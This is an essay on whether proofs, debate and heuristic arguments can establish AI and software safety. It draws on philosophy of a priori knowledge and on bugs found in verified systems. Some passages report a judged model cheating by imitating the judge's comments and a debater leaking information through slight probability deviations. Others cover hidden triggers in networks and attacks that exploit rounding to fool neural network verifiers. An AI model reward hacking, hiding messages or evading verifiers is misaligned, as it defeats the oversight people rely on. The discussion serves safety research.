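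Experiments on real debates have had mixed results. In several early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and debate made the judge more accurate. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2025 that this benefit had not carried over to tasks where the debaters had little or no extra information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results on tasks with checkable answers. But according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), humans and AI judges respond differently to debate. This poses a difficulty for the sketch, which uses an AI model in place of human judges for most of the training.

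*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes experiments in which one AI model judged another's solutions. In ordinary training, the model being judged learned to cheat, for instance by inserting comments made to look like the judge's. With debate training, its accuracy on new problems stayed at its peak instead of declining. The experimenters also warn that a stable win rate does not show that training has settled, since both players may still be changing their strategies. This warning affects the premise in the table that looked easiest to support by experiment.

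Even if training finds honest play, honesty may not be enough for safety. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can often choose among many winning arguments and can use this freedom for another purpose. In the protocol they study, a debater reports probabilities and can alter them slightly without losing. Each report passes on little information, but the total may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small deviations that persist over several rounds, though this gives the judge more work. Buhl and colleagues had already listed true but misleading statements as a danger that debate might miss.

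### Compact proofs of small networks

Theorems about debate do not describe what is inside the trained network. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved results about trained networks themselves in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to find the largest number in a short list, and proved a lower limit on how often each one gives the right answer.

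The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list. It gives the network's exact accuracy, but it quickly becomes too long as the lists grow. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million lists of four, and each further position multiplies the total by 64. A shorter proof has to use an explanation of how the network works, for example that it gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the one that gets the most. The proof can then cover many lists at once, but it has to allow for the worst effect of everything the explanation leaves out.

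Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy for the same network. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful explanation of the network's mechanism gave a better guarantee. So a developer can improve a proof by understanding the network better, and can judge a proposed explanation by the guarantee it supports.

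The main obstacle was that the networks contained small irregularities with no apparent pattern. Suppose a calculation contains 100 leftover errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. Without more information about them, a proof has to allow for a total error of 1, in case they all have the same sign. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 0.1. In a large network with many layers, worst-case limits like these can grow until the proof guarantees nothing useful.

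### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, who co-invented debate, wants to estimate the effect of such errors without proving a limit on it. In a heuristic argument, researchers start from default assumptions and revise their estimate when they find a reason to. The most important default is the presumption of independence, by which they treat two things as unrelated until they have a reason to think otherwise.

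For example, one number in four is divisible by 4 and one in nine is divisible by 9. If these properties are unrelated, one number in 36 has both, or about 28 of the numbers up to 1,000. The correct count is 27. The same reasoning gives about 42 numbers divisible by both 4 and 6, but the correct count is 83. The properties are related because both require the number to be even. Half of all numbers are even, and of these, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6. The revised estimate is

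1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12,

or about 83 numbers up to 1,000.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a general procedure of this kind, in which an algorithm first treats every part of an expression as independent and then corrects for the relationships it learns about. Mathematicians often reason this way and get good results, but according to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), there was no formal framework for writing down or checking such arguments.

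A heuristic argument could estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in tests. Suppose the system with 100 leftover errors fails only if they add up to 0.5 or more, which requires at least 75 of them to be positive. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of failure is about one in 3.5 million. By the 3/n rule, an assessor would need more than ten million tests without a failure to support a figure this low, but the heuristic estimate takes one short calculation.

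Now suppose someone inspects the network and finds that the errors come in 25 groups of four, and that the errors in each group always have the same sign. At least 19 of the 25 groups must then be positive, which has a probability of about one in 137. The network has not changed, and each error is as small as before, but the estimated risk is about 25,000 times higher.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) tested methods for this task in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used small language models and chose outputs that were rare but still measurable with an enormous number of samples. One method extrapolated from the numbers inside the network. Another searched for inputs that produce the rare output and corrected for the bias this introduced. With the same amount of computing, both were more accurate than ordinary sampling, and the search was more accurate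 than the extrapolation. The success of the search supports adversarial testing as much as reasoning about a network's internals. The experiment also concerned single words from small models, which are much easier to define than a catastrophic action by a large one.

A heuristic estimate carries no guarantee, and one new fact can overturn it. A proof that the risk is at most one in a million stays valid despite later discoveries, as long as its premises hold. Butler and Finelli warned against assuming that separately written programs fail independently, and their warning also applies here because a heuristic argument starts with the same kind of assumption.

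Defenders can reply that the assumption is only a starting point. Developers can inspect every weight of a network for relationships that make failures more likely, whereas nobody can inspect programmers' minds to see whether they will make the same mistake. Developers can also compare heuristic estimates with sampling for events that are common enough to count. And for large networks, the alternative is usually a test record rather than a proof, which provides even less evidence about rare failures.

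This is a good case for developing the method, but a low estimate is only as reliable as the search for relationships it is based on. If a malicious developer has hidden a trigger in the network, or training has produced one by accident, and the search misses it, the estimate will rest on the assumption that the parts of the trigger are unrelated. The method's estimates could still match sampling on common events, so that check would not reveal the mistake. A high estimate is more immediately useful, because developers can use it to decide where to look for a failure before anyone has seen one.

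Heuristic arguments might also help with the largest gap in the debate sketch. Buhl and colleagues suggest using them to judge whether a model stopped improving because it had reached the best play or because it had failed to explore. The answer depends on how training shaped the network. The theorems about debate cannot settle that, and test results alone may not either.

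## Whether a priori reasoning can give certainty

A safety case that includes a proof relies on somebody's reasoning. Fetzer denied that anyone can be certain how a physical machine will behave, but he thought certainty was possible in pure mathematics. Philosophers disagree about that claim too. If even a theorem falls short of certainty, assessors have to lower their confidence in a proof before considering any of its premises.

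### Whether a priori justification can be wrong

René Descartes thought in the seventeenth century that reasoning gives certainty if it starts from evident truths and moves by evident steps. Nobody can keep every step of a long deduction in view at once, so at the end a reader only remembers having checked the earlier ones. Tyler Burge (1993) notes in *Content Preservation* that Descartes admitted this makes mistakes more likely but still counted the result as certain.

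Gottlob Frege's mistake gave later philosophers a reason to be less confident that a priori reasoning can give certainty. In 1893, he based arithmetic on a principle he took to be a law of logic. It implies that for any condition there is a collection of exactly the things that meet it. In 1902, Bertrand Russell asked him about the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. This collection would be a member of itself if and only if it were not, which is a contradiction. Frege's principle was therefore false, although he had thought about it for years. Russell found the mistake by reasoning alone.

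Most philosophers who now defend a priori justification accept that it is fallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* likens it to perception and memory in this respect. Someone might have a priori justification for believing that every event has a cause, even if some events have none.

Laurence BonJour argued in *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998) that reason can give direct insight into why a claim must be true, but that people can mistake something else for such an insight. In a later survey, *A priori knowledge and justification, recent work on* (2005), he divided opponents of this kind of view into moderate empiricists, who accept a priori justification only for matters of definition or meaning, and radical empiricists, who reject it altogether.

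BonJour's main argument against the radicals is that observation alone cannot justify the step from observations to a conclusion that goes beyond them. Suppose an engineer measures a braking rate of 5 m/s² and concludes that the vehicle will stop within 50 metres. The measurement supports her premise, but not the step from the premise to the conclusion. If she supports that step with another measurement, she needs a further step from that measurement to her conclusion. Someone who rejects all a priori justification can therefore conclude nothing beyond what they have observed. Even testers rely on a priori reasoning when they use the 3/n rule to interpret a record with no failures, because the rule is a mathematical result.

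Albert Casullo points out that "independent of experience" can mean either that a belief's support comes from something other than experience or that no experience can overturn the belief. *Knowledge, A Priori*, his article in the Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an argument that the second is too strong a requirement.

A student can learn that 7,919 is prime by reading it in a table or by dividing 7,919 by the 23 primes below 89. If the table's publisher then sends out a correction stating that the number is not prime, she has a reason to give up the belief if she took it from the table, and a reason to doubt her divisions if she did the calculation. If a priori knowledge had to be immune to such evidence, she could not know by calculation anything she could also look up in a table. She plainly can, so the requirement must be too strong.

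Philip Kitcher kept the strong requirement that a way of forming beliefs gives a priori knowledge only if it would justify them whatever the person had experienced. He concluded that mathematical knowledge is not a priori. Mark McEvoy's *Kitcher, Mathematical Intuition, and Experience* (2007) summarises one of Kitcher's arguments. Someone finds an axiom obvious, then meets mathematical experts who insist that it is false. Their insistence would undermine her belief, so her intuition did not meet the requirement even before she met them.

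Kitcher's own account of mathematical knowledge, in *The Nature of Mathematical Knowledge* (1983), is historical. He argues that people first learned arithmetic by collecting and arranging objects, and that each generation has extended what its teachers passed on. In his view, a mathematician today is justified in her beliefs partly because she belongs to a community with a sound history. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had described the role of colleagues in much the same way.

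McEvoy replies that the argument does not affect intuition if intuition is just part of our ordinary ability to reason. Casullo's distinction suggests another reply, that the absence of hostile experts is not what supports the belief. I find Kitcher more convincing about how people come to trust theorems than about where a theorem's support comes from.

Both accounts imply that a failed test or a reviewer's doubt can count against a theorem in a safety case, so developers cannot dismiss the test or the doubt by pointing to the proof.

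### Theorems that a machine has checked

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) traces the problem back to the 1850s. Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few regions as possible. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that any such map must contain at least one of them. But a map that contains one of these arrangements cannot be the smallest that needs five colours, so no map needs five. A computer took more than a thousand hours to check the arrangements, and nobody could repeat this work by hand.

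Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense, because no mathematician could survey it from beginning to end. The only evidence for a crucial step was the computer's output, and he compared using the computer to running an experiment. In a passage reproduced in the slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*, he concludes that mathematicians can know the theorem "only a posteriori" because their computer and program might be faulty.

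Swart (1980) replied that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them. But this does not settle the matter, as Casullo's student shows, because a particular mathematician may know the four-colour theorem only by relying on a machine, although someone could in principle establish it by reasoning alone.

Burge gives a more direct answer, which starts from Descartes's long deductions. When a mathematician reaches step 40 of a proof, she relies on her memory of step 3 without arguing that she remembers proving it, that her memory is usually reliable, and that step 3 is therefore probably true. Burge concludes that memory preserves her justification without becoming part of it. Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* quotes him as writing that such a process "adds no force to a justification".

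Burge thinks that hearing or reading someone's words can play the same role. If a colleague who has proved a theorem tells someone about it, the listener may then know it a priori too, even though she learned it by hearing. In 1998, he extended the account to computer-aided proofs.

He and Tymoczko part over whether the computer's reliability is a premise. On Tymoczko's account, a mathematician reasons as follows:

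1. The computer reported that every arrangement passed the check.
2. A computer running this program gives correct reports.
3. Therefore, every arrangement passes.

She can know the two premises only by observation, so her knowledge of the conclusion is empirical. On Burge's account, she may accept the conclusion directly when she understands the report. The computer has to be reliable, and she must have no good reason to doubt it, but she does not need to argue from its reliability.

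Burge's comparison is weakest when nobody has ever gone through the steps of the proof. Memory preserves a justification that the mathematician once had, and a colleague passes on one that he still has. It is less clear what justification a computer preserves. A defender can answer that the programmers understood why each kind of step is valid, even though they never saw most of the steps.

Tymoczko's account also has trouble with long proofs by hand, for which mathematicians rely on paper, memory and referees. If the reliability of each is a premise, mathematicians know few difficult theorems a priori. Tymoczko can reply that a mathematician could still survey such a proof, but whether she could depends on how long she is willing to spend on it.

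Burge explicitly leaves certainty aside, so on either account an assessor who trusts a proof checker can be wrong. But on Tymoczko's account she first needs evidence that the checker works, while on Burge's she may trust it until she has a reason to doubt it. Airbus had to take the stricter approach with its proof tool, and that approach is wiser if lives depend on the result.

### Hume's regress

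In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume accepts that the rules of mathematics are certain. But he argues that people make mistakes when they apply the rules, so they should take into account how often they have been wrong. He concludes that "all knowledge degenerates into probability".

Hume gives the example of merchants, who do not rely on the certainty of numbers but set out their accounts in a way that makes them more trustworthy than the accountant's skill alone would. A long sum consists of short ones, so if every short sum were certain, the total would be certain too. Since nobody is certain of a long total, Hume infers that even the short sums are slightly less than certain. For example, if a clerk makes one slip in 10,000 additions, a column of 1,000 additions will contain at least one slip about 9.5% of the time.

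In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* (2018), Peter Millican largely accepts this part of the argument, though he notes that truths people grasp immediately may be an exception. He imagines someone who will lose $1,000 if she solves a quadratic equation wrongly. If she has solved 95% of such equations correctly, she should be willing to pay $50 for insurance against a mistake.

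Hume then argues that the estimate of 95% is itself a fallible judgement, so reason obliges her to allow for mistakes in it, then for mistakes in that allowance, and so on forever. Each new doubt reduces her confidence in the solution, until none is left. If every round multiplied her confidence by 0.95, it would fall below a half after 14 rounds and below 1% after 90.

But multiplying in this way leaves out a possibility. She may misjudge her own reliability and still solve the equation correctly. Let q be the probability that the judgement at one level is sound, and p the probability that the judgement below it is. Suppose the lower judgement is sound 95% of the time if the higher one is, and half the time if it is not. Then

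p = 0.95q + 0.5(1 − q).

Her confidence is 95% with one level of doubt, about 93% with two, and about 92% with three. If the levels go on forever, p and q both settle at 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. A change at one level changes the level below by only 45% as much, so a doubt ten levels up can change her confidence in the solution by at most about 0.03 percentage points.

Millican points out that Hume's zero probably means indifference, which is 50% on the modern scale. Confidence would fall to 50% if an unsound judgement made the one below it as likely to be wrong as a sound judgement makes it right, which would change the 0.5 in the formula to 0.05. This assumption is hard to believe, because someone who has misjudged her record at quadratic equations has not usually got 95% of them wrong.

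Further reflection may also leave confidence unchanged or raise it. This objection goes back to Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid. If the solver thinks her true reliability is equally likely to be 93% or 97%, the average is still 95%, and the insurance is still worth $50.

Millican's main objection is that a person is not rationally obliged to keep checking her own reliability at higher and higher levels. Checking her record at equations makes sense because the record contains information. Checking how well she estimates her own reliability makes sense only if she has information about that too, such as a list of her past estimates. It is very hard to think of a realistic case in which she would have new information at still higher levels.

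Hume thought that nobody had ever sincerely held the sceptical conclusion, and he used the argument to show that belief depends on human nature as well as on reasoning. An assessor can use part of this argument by discounting a proof once, according to how often comparable proofs have turned out wrong. Rushby's allowance for an unsound theorem prover is a discount of this kind. A further discount needs new information, such as evidence that somebody miscounted the errors.

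### Rational doubt about a logical truth

In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, David Christensen (2007) asks how confident someone should be in a theorem that she has proved and checked several times. He thinks she should not bet her house against a nickel that the proof is correct, since she has made mistakes in her chequebook despite checking it repeatedly. If she thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that a mistake has led her to believe a false theorem, her confidence in the theorem can be at most 99.9%.

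She might answer that her proof of T also proves that M is false, and so leaves no room for doubt. Christensen replies by supposing that, just after she finishes the proof, a trusted colleague tells her someone has been putting a drug in people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of people prone to reasoning errors that they do not notice. If affected people get half of such proofs wrong, her confidence should fall to about 50%, even if she is one of the unaffected 1% and her proof is flawless, because she has no way to tell whether she is affected. Her answer would have allowed her to ignore the drug, so it cannot be right when no drug is involved either.

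She also cannot remove the doubt by consulting her own results. If she could be certain of 10,000 theorems, she could conclude that she had been right 10,000 times in a row, even though nobody else had checked any of them. Christensen compares this to a driver who learns the fuel level from the gauge, then concludes that the gauge is accurate because its reading matches that level. Similarly, a proof checker's record of accepting 10,000 proofs is no evidence that it is sound. Developers would learn more by giving the proofs to an independent checker, or by giving the original checker invalid proofs to see whether it rejects them.

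Christensen's argument raises a problem for the probability calculations that assessors use. Under the standard rules of probability, every logical truth has a probability of 1, whatever the evidence. Given a definition of the programming language, logic alone determines whether a program's code meets its formal specification. An assessor who followed the rules strictly would therefore have to assign the claim that the code meets its specification a probability of 0 or 1, not an intermediate value such as 99.9%.

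In Christensen's view, three ideals conflict here: respecting logic, following one's evidence, and keeping one's confidence in a conclusion in line with one's confidence in the reasoning behind it. Even a flawless reasoner cannot satisfy all three if she has limited information about herself. She must either be certain of T and ignore the possibility of a mistake, or be less than certain and hold beliefs that do not fully respect logic. Christensen still considers logical coherence an ideal, but one that people have to balance against others, as scientists balance simplicity against fit with the data.

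A practical way around the problem is to assign the probability to the event that this proof checker has accepted a proof of a false statement, instead of to the theorem. Christensen considers a similar idea and objects that it ignores whether the reasoning was sound. A good reasoner and a bad one may have the same doubts about themselves and reach the same conclusion, but the good reasoner's belief is more rational. This objection matters less to an assessor who cannot tell which kind of reasoner she is dealing with and has to rely on track records.

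### Whether the distinction matters

Some philosophers doubt that the line between a priori and empirical knowledge is worth drawing. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) attacked the idea that some truths depend only on meanings and others on facts. He also denied that statements can be tested against experience one at a time. He argued that when a prediction fails, people can restore consistency by changing any of the beliefs that led to it, including the laws of logic.

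Suppose an engineer calculates that a vehicle will stop within 50 metres, but it takes 60. She could in principle blame the algebra, but whether Quine or BonJour is right, she will first check her premises about the brakes, the road or the tape measure. Quine can explain this by saying that a change to algebra would upset nearly everything else she believes. BonJour answers that she needs some standard for deciding that the measurement conflicts with her beliefs at all, and that she cannot take every such standard from experience.

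Timothy Williamson accepts that people can distinguish a priori from a posteriori knowledge but considers the distinction superficial. *How Deep is the Distinction between A Priori and A Posteriori Knowledge?* compares the claim "All crimson things are red", which looks a priori, with "All recent volumes of *Who's Who* are red", which looks empirical. Someone might judge both in the same way, by imagining an example and noticing its colour, using skills they acquired by looking at things. Williamson concludes that experience does more than supply the concepts, although it is not strictly evidence either.

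He also asks what "experience" means. If it covers only the outer senses, knowing that one has a headache would count as a priori. If it includes inner experience, following a proof is an experience too, so it is hard to see what would still be a priori.

Boghossian, in *Do We Have Reason to Doubt the Importance of the Distinction*, defends the distinction between a priori and a posteriori knowledge with a simpler pair of claims, "It's sunny" and "If it's sunny, then it's sunny". Someone has to check the weather to know the first, but not the second. A defender can add that a man who imagines a volume of *Who's Who* to judge whether it is red draws on his memory of actual volumes. If the publisher had switched to blue covers, he could still recognise red, but his belief that the volumes are red would be false.

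A safety assessor needs the distinction only to decide whether to recheck the algebra or test the brakes, so it does not have to be philosophically deep.

### Why a safety claim is always partly empirical

An engineer can know the stopping-distance theorem a priori without knowing a priori that the vehicle in the depot will stop in time. Suppose two vehicles were built from the same drawings, but only one stops within 50 metres because the other has worn brakes. The theorem and the reasoning behind it are the same for both, so reasoning alone gives her no more support for trusting the good vehicle than the bad one. To tell them apart, she has to examine the brakes or rely on someone who has.

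The same argument applies to any real system if a faulty copy could fit the same mathematical description. The faulty copy might be software running on a damaged processor, or a copy of the DNA synthesiser in which someone has replaced a part.

A definition can give a priori knowledge, but applying it to a particular vehicle still requires testing. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that people can know some facts a priori even though things might have been otherwise. If someone defines a metre as the length of a certain bar at a certain time, he knows without measuring that the bar was then a metre long. The engineer could likewise define a "Class A vehicle" as one that satisfies all the premises of the theorem. She would then know a priori that every Class A vehicle stops within the calculated distance, but she would have to test the vehicle in the depot to find out whether it belongs to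 Class A.

### Impossibility results as a test case

The most promising exceptions are proofs that no computer can do a certain thing. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A variant of his argument concerns safety directly. Suppose a developer claims to have a monitor that reads any program and always correctly answers whether it will ever send data to the internet. A programmer could then write a program that does the following:

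- It runs the monitor on a copy of its own code.
- If the monitor answers "it will never send data", it sends some.
- If the monitor answers "it will send data", it stops without sending any.

Any answer the monitor gives about this program is wrong, so no such monitor exists. The proof doesn't rely on examining a computer, and it covers programs that nobody has written yet.

Applying the result to a monitor in a real data centre still requires a premise about the world, namely that the troublesome program can run the monitor. If the monitor needs an hour on a large computer and the programs it judges get a minute on a small one, that premise is false, and the argument does not rule out a monitor that is right about all of those programs.

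Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. If it gets no outside input and is still running after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. A larger computer could therefore decide in principle whether any program on the small one stops, although 2¹⁰⁰ steps (about 10³⁰) would take far too long.

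These impossibility results also limit what monitors can do, so the results are better suited to warnings than to claims of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to use impossibility results to constrain a superhuman AI, but such results only protect people if the AI would have to do the impossible thing to cause harm. For example, an attacker can succeed by finding one flaw in one program, even if no method can predict what every program will do.

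Cryptography has a better example, the one-time pad. The sender combines each bit of a message with one bit of a random key that is used only once. For a 100-bit message, each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages fits the intercepted text with exactly one key, and all keys are equally likely. An eavesdropper therefore can't learn anything about the content from the text except its length, however intelligent she is or however fast her computer. But this theorem assumes that the key is random, secret and never reused. The theorem was still true in the 1940s, but Soviet agencies used some pads that their manufacturer had printed twice, and American codebreakers read parts of thousands of messages.

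A defender could fall back on a claim that needs no physics, but applying it to a real system would still require observation. If five letters are in four pigeonholes, at least two letters share one. This holds for real letters, but somebody has to count the letters and the pigeonholes to know that it applies. Without the count, the argument uses only a principle that is true of every collection of objects, so it cannot distinguish a safe machine from a dangerous one.

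An empirical premise can be more certain than a theorem. Most people would be more confident that they had counted five letters correctly than that they had found every mistake in a 200-page proof.

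## How often proofs and safety calculations turn out wrong

An assessor who discounts a proof for possible mistakes has to decide how large the discount should be. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for scientific reports that put a very small probability on a very large disaster. Such a report gives the probability of the disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

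P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report supplies only P(X | A), so its readers have to estimate the rest.

Take some purely illustrative figures. A report calculates a risk of one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the disaster has only a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The total risk is

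10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or about a thousand times the reported figure. If the scientists refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would fall by only 0.1%. But if the report had put the risk at 10%, the same doubts would hardly have mattered.

For a proof of safety, P(X | A) is zero if A means that the premises and the specification are correct as well as the theorem. The whole risk is then P(X | not A)P(not A). If the assessor sets P(X | not A) to 1, the result is Littlewood's limit, under which a program's chance of failing is at most its probability of being imperfect.

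Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into three parts: the theory is adequate, the model is adequate, and the calculation is correct. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the earth, for example, astronomers take a theory of gravity, build a model with the positions and masses of the bodies that matter, and then calculate. If the calculation is independent of the other two parts,

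P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation).

If an assessor is 99.9% sure of the theory and 99% sure of both the model and the calculation, the argument has about a 2.1% chance of being flawed. A perfect proof checker would remove only the doubt about the calculation, which would lower the chance to 1.1%.

### Error rates in published work

Nobody has reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues collected figures from other fields. Journals had retracted about six in 100,000 papers in a large medical database. The estimated rate, based on a statistical model, would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Most retractions between 1982 and 2002 were due to honest errors. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained a mistake,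 usually from rounding or copying.

Studies of hospital drug charts imply that staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are more careful, but probably not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a one in 1,000 chance of error for each simple calculation. At that rate, an argument with 30 calculations has about a 3% chance of containing at least one mistake.

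These figures are only a rough guide. Errors on a busy hospital ward are a poor model for errors by physicists who check each other's work for months, and a rounding error in a medical paper rarely reverses its conclusion. Retractions, on the other hand, only count the flaws that somebody noticed and considered serious. The evidence makes an error rate of one in a million hard to believe for an ordinary scientific argument, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a rate of one in 100 from one in 10,000.

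Careful reasoning about a short program can also fail. A standard Java routine for searching a sorted list contained a bug for nine years. The routine finds the middle of the list by adding the positions of its two ends and halving the sum. In a list of more than about a billion items, the sum can exceed the largest number that the 32-bit format can hold and turn negative. The computer scientist Jon Bentley had published a proof that essentially the same program was correct in a well-known textbook. His reasoning was valid for whole numbers of any size, so the fault was in the system model, which left out the 32-bit limit.

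### Whether the formula inflates every risk

If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, allowing for a flaw in its argument will nearly always raise the estimate, because the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw can also mean that the risk is lower than the report claims.

A more serious worry is that the formula might seem to forbid even ordinary acts, such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that this will destroy the world, and with enough lives at stake, even a tiny probability matters. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible mechanism by which a falling pencil could do this, so the world is just as likely to end because someone keeps hold of the pencil, and the two risks cancel out. This reply does not help the operator of a particle collider, because physicists have described ways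 a collision might cause a disaster, and leaving the machine off carries no matching risk.

The answer also depends heavily on P(X | not A). In the example, if the reader had put this at one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total would have been two in a billion, close to the original report's figure. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad objects when people arguing about humanity's long-term future do something similar, assigning a probability such as 1% to a dramatic claim without giving much evidence for it. He argues that anyone can invent such claims, and that most must have tiny probabilities because they contradict each other. For example, he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to the claim that everyone in the future will be tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols. Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom he was criticising, replied that his own figures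 were only illustrations and that the carols claim is far less credible than the claims he had in mind.

Thorstad's demand also applies to the formula from Ord and colleagues, though he was not writing about them. A flaw in a report does not by itself make a disaster likely, so P(X | not A) needs a separate argument. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that when doing nothing is also a choice, people have to use contested expert estimates because they have nothing better.

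Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reported risk of one in a billion should be taken at face value, the other 10% is the chance that the true risk is one in a million. The overall risk is then about one in ten million, still a hundred times the reported figure. An assessor could also doubt the 90%, as in Hume's regress, but would need new information to justify a particular correction.

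I think the formula is more useful for showing the limits of what a report can establish than for calculating a risk. A single argument can support a probability of one in a billion only if there are good reasons to believe both that the argument is very unlikely to be flawed and that a flaw would probably be harmless.

### Faults in verified software

Researchers have looked for faults in software that others had proved correct. One example is the compiler CompCert, which translates C into machine code and has a proof that most of the translation preserves what the program does.

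*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random valid C programs. The researchers gave each program to several compilers, ran the compiled programs and compared their outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and translated others wrongly without warning.

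CompCert did have faults, but as Klein had told Paulson, they were in parts the proof did not cover. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the finding that all the other compilers had bugs in the middle stages of translation, where they analyse and improve the program, but CompCert had none there. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a wrong translation, after about six years of processor time.

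If each test had taken a second, six years would have allowed about 190 million tests. By the 3/n rule, the rate of wrong translations would be below about 1.6 in 100 million, at least for the kind of random programs that Csmith generates. This evidence combines proof and testing, and it is much better than the evidence for most verified programs.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) covers three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which is software that runs on several computers at once. The researchers reviewed and tested the systems and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned incorrect results to users, and others invalidated the guarantees the proofs were supposed to give.

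Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, posted this finding to the System Safety Mailing List. Faria (2017) replied that the summary by itself might mislead, and quoted where the bugs were:

- in the specifications;
- in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the operating system;
- in the auxiliary tools used for verification.

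The researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate, and found none.

MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* illustrate how a specification can go wrong by leaving open whether the system carries out a request at most once. Suppose a customer asks a bank to transfer £50, gets no reply and sends the request again. If the specification allows both requests to take effect, a verified program can transfer £50 more than the customer intended, even though the proof contains no mistake.

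*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher tested a verified version of zlib, a widely used data compression program, by feeding it random inputs. The tests revealed two faults. One let an attacker overload the program, which no specification had ruled out. The other was in the runtime of the programming language Lean, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The proved code had no known errors.

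In all five programs, the faults that people found were in a specification, in a premise about other software, or in the verification tools. This is encouraging for proofs, but five programs are a small sample. If none of five proofs has missed a fault, an assessor can claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of such proofs do, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. That bound is far above a probability of imperfection of one in 10,000. The five programs are also not a random sample, and people did not search them all equally thoroughly.

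### Rounding errors in verified neural networks

Proofs about neural networks usually treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives a simple example. In a common number format, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ can give 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and the computer rounds it down to 2⁵³. Doing the subtraction first gives 1.

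Suppose a driverless car's network contains this calculation and brakes when the result is 1. A verifier that works with exact numbers proves that the car will brake. The car brakes on one processor but not on another that adds the numbers in a different order. Real networks rarely contain such extreme numbers by accident. A tiny rounding error usually matters only when the network is almost undecided between two answers.

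An attacker can look for those cases. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) considers one attacker who can only choose the inputs to a fixed network and another who can also choose the network's structure and weights. The first attacker can search for images close to the point where the network changes its answer. For some of these images, the verifier reported that no small change could alter the answer, although such a change existed. The second attacker could also fool CROWN, a verifier that calculates conservative bounds instead of exact ones.

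The mathematics of the verification method was correct in these attacks. The error can be careless rounding in the verifier, or the false premise that a deployed network that rounds its numbers behaves like the exact version the verifier analyzes. Developers can include rounding in the system model, which makes the proof harder, or build networks that calculate only with whole numbers. They also have to make sure the deployed computer carries out the operations in the order assumed in the proof.

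### Soundness bugs in proof checkers

A soundness bug in a proof checker lets someone prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes such bugs in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each proof, as rare but not unknown. In the summer of 2026, people found several within weeks, often with help from AI models.

According to Lean (2026), its developers fixed a bug on 22 July after Patrick Hulin found it with the help of an OpenAI model. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, which already gave them simpler ways to cheat. The recommended way of checking untrusted proofs, with a separate tool called comparator, was not vulnerable.

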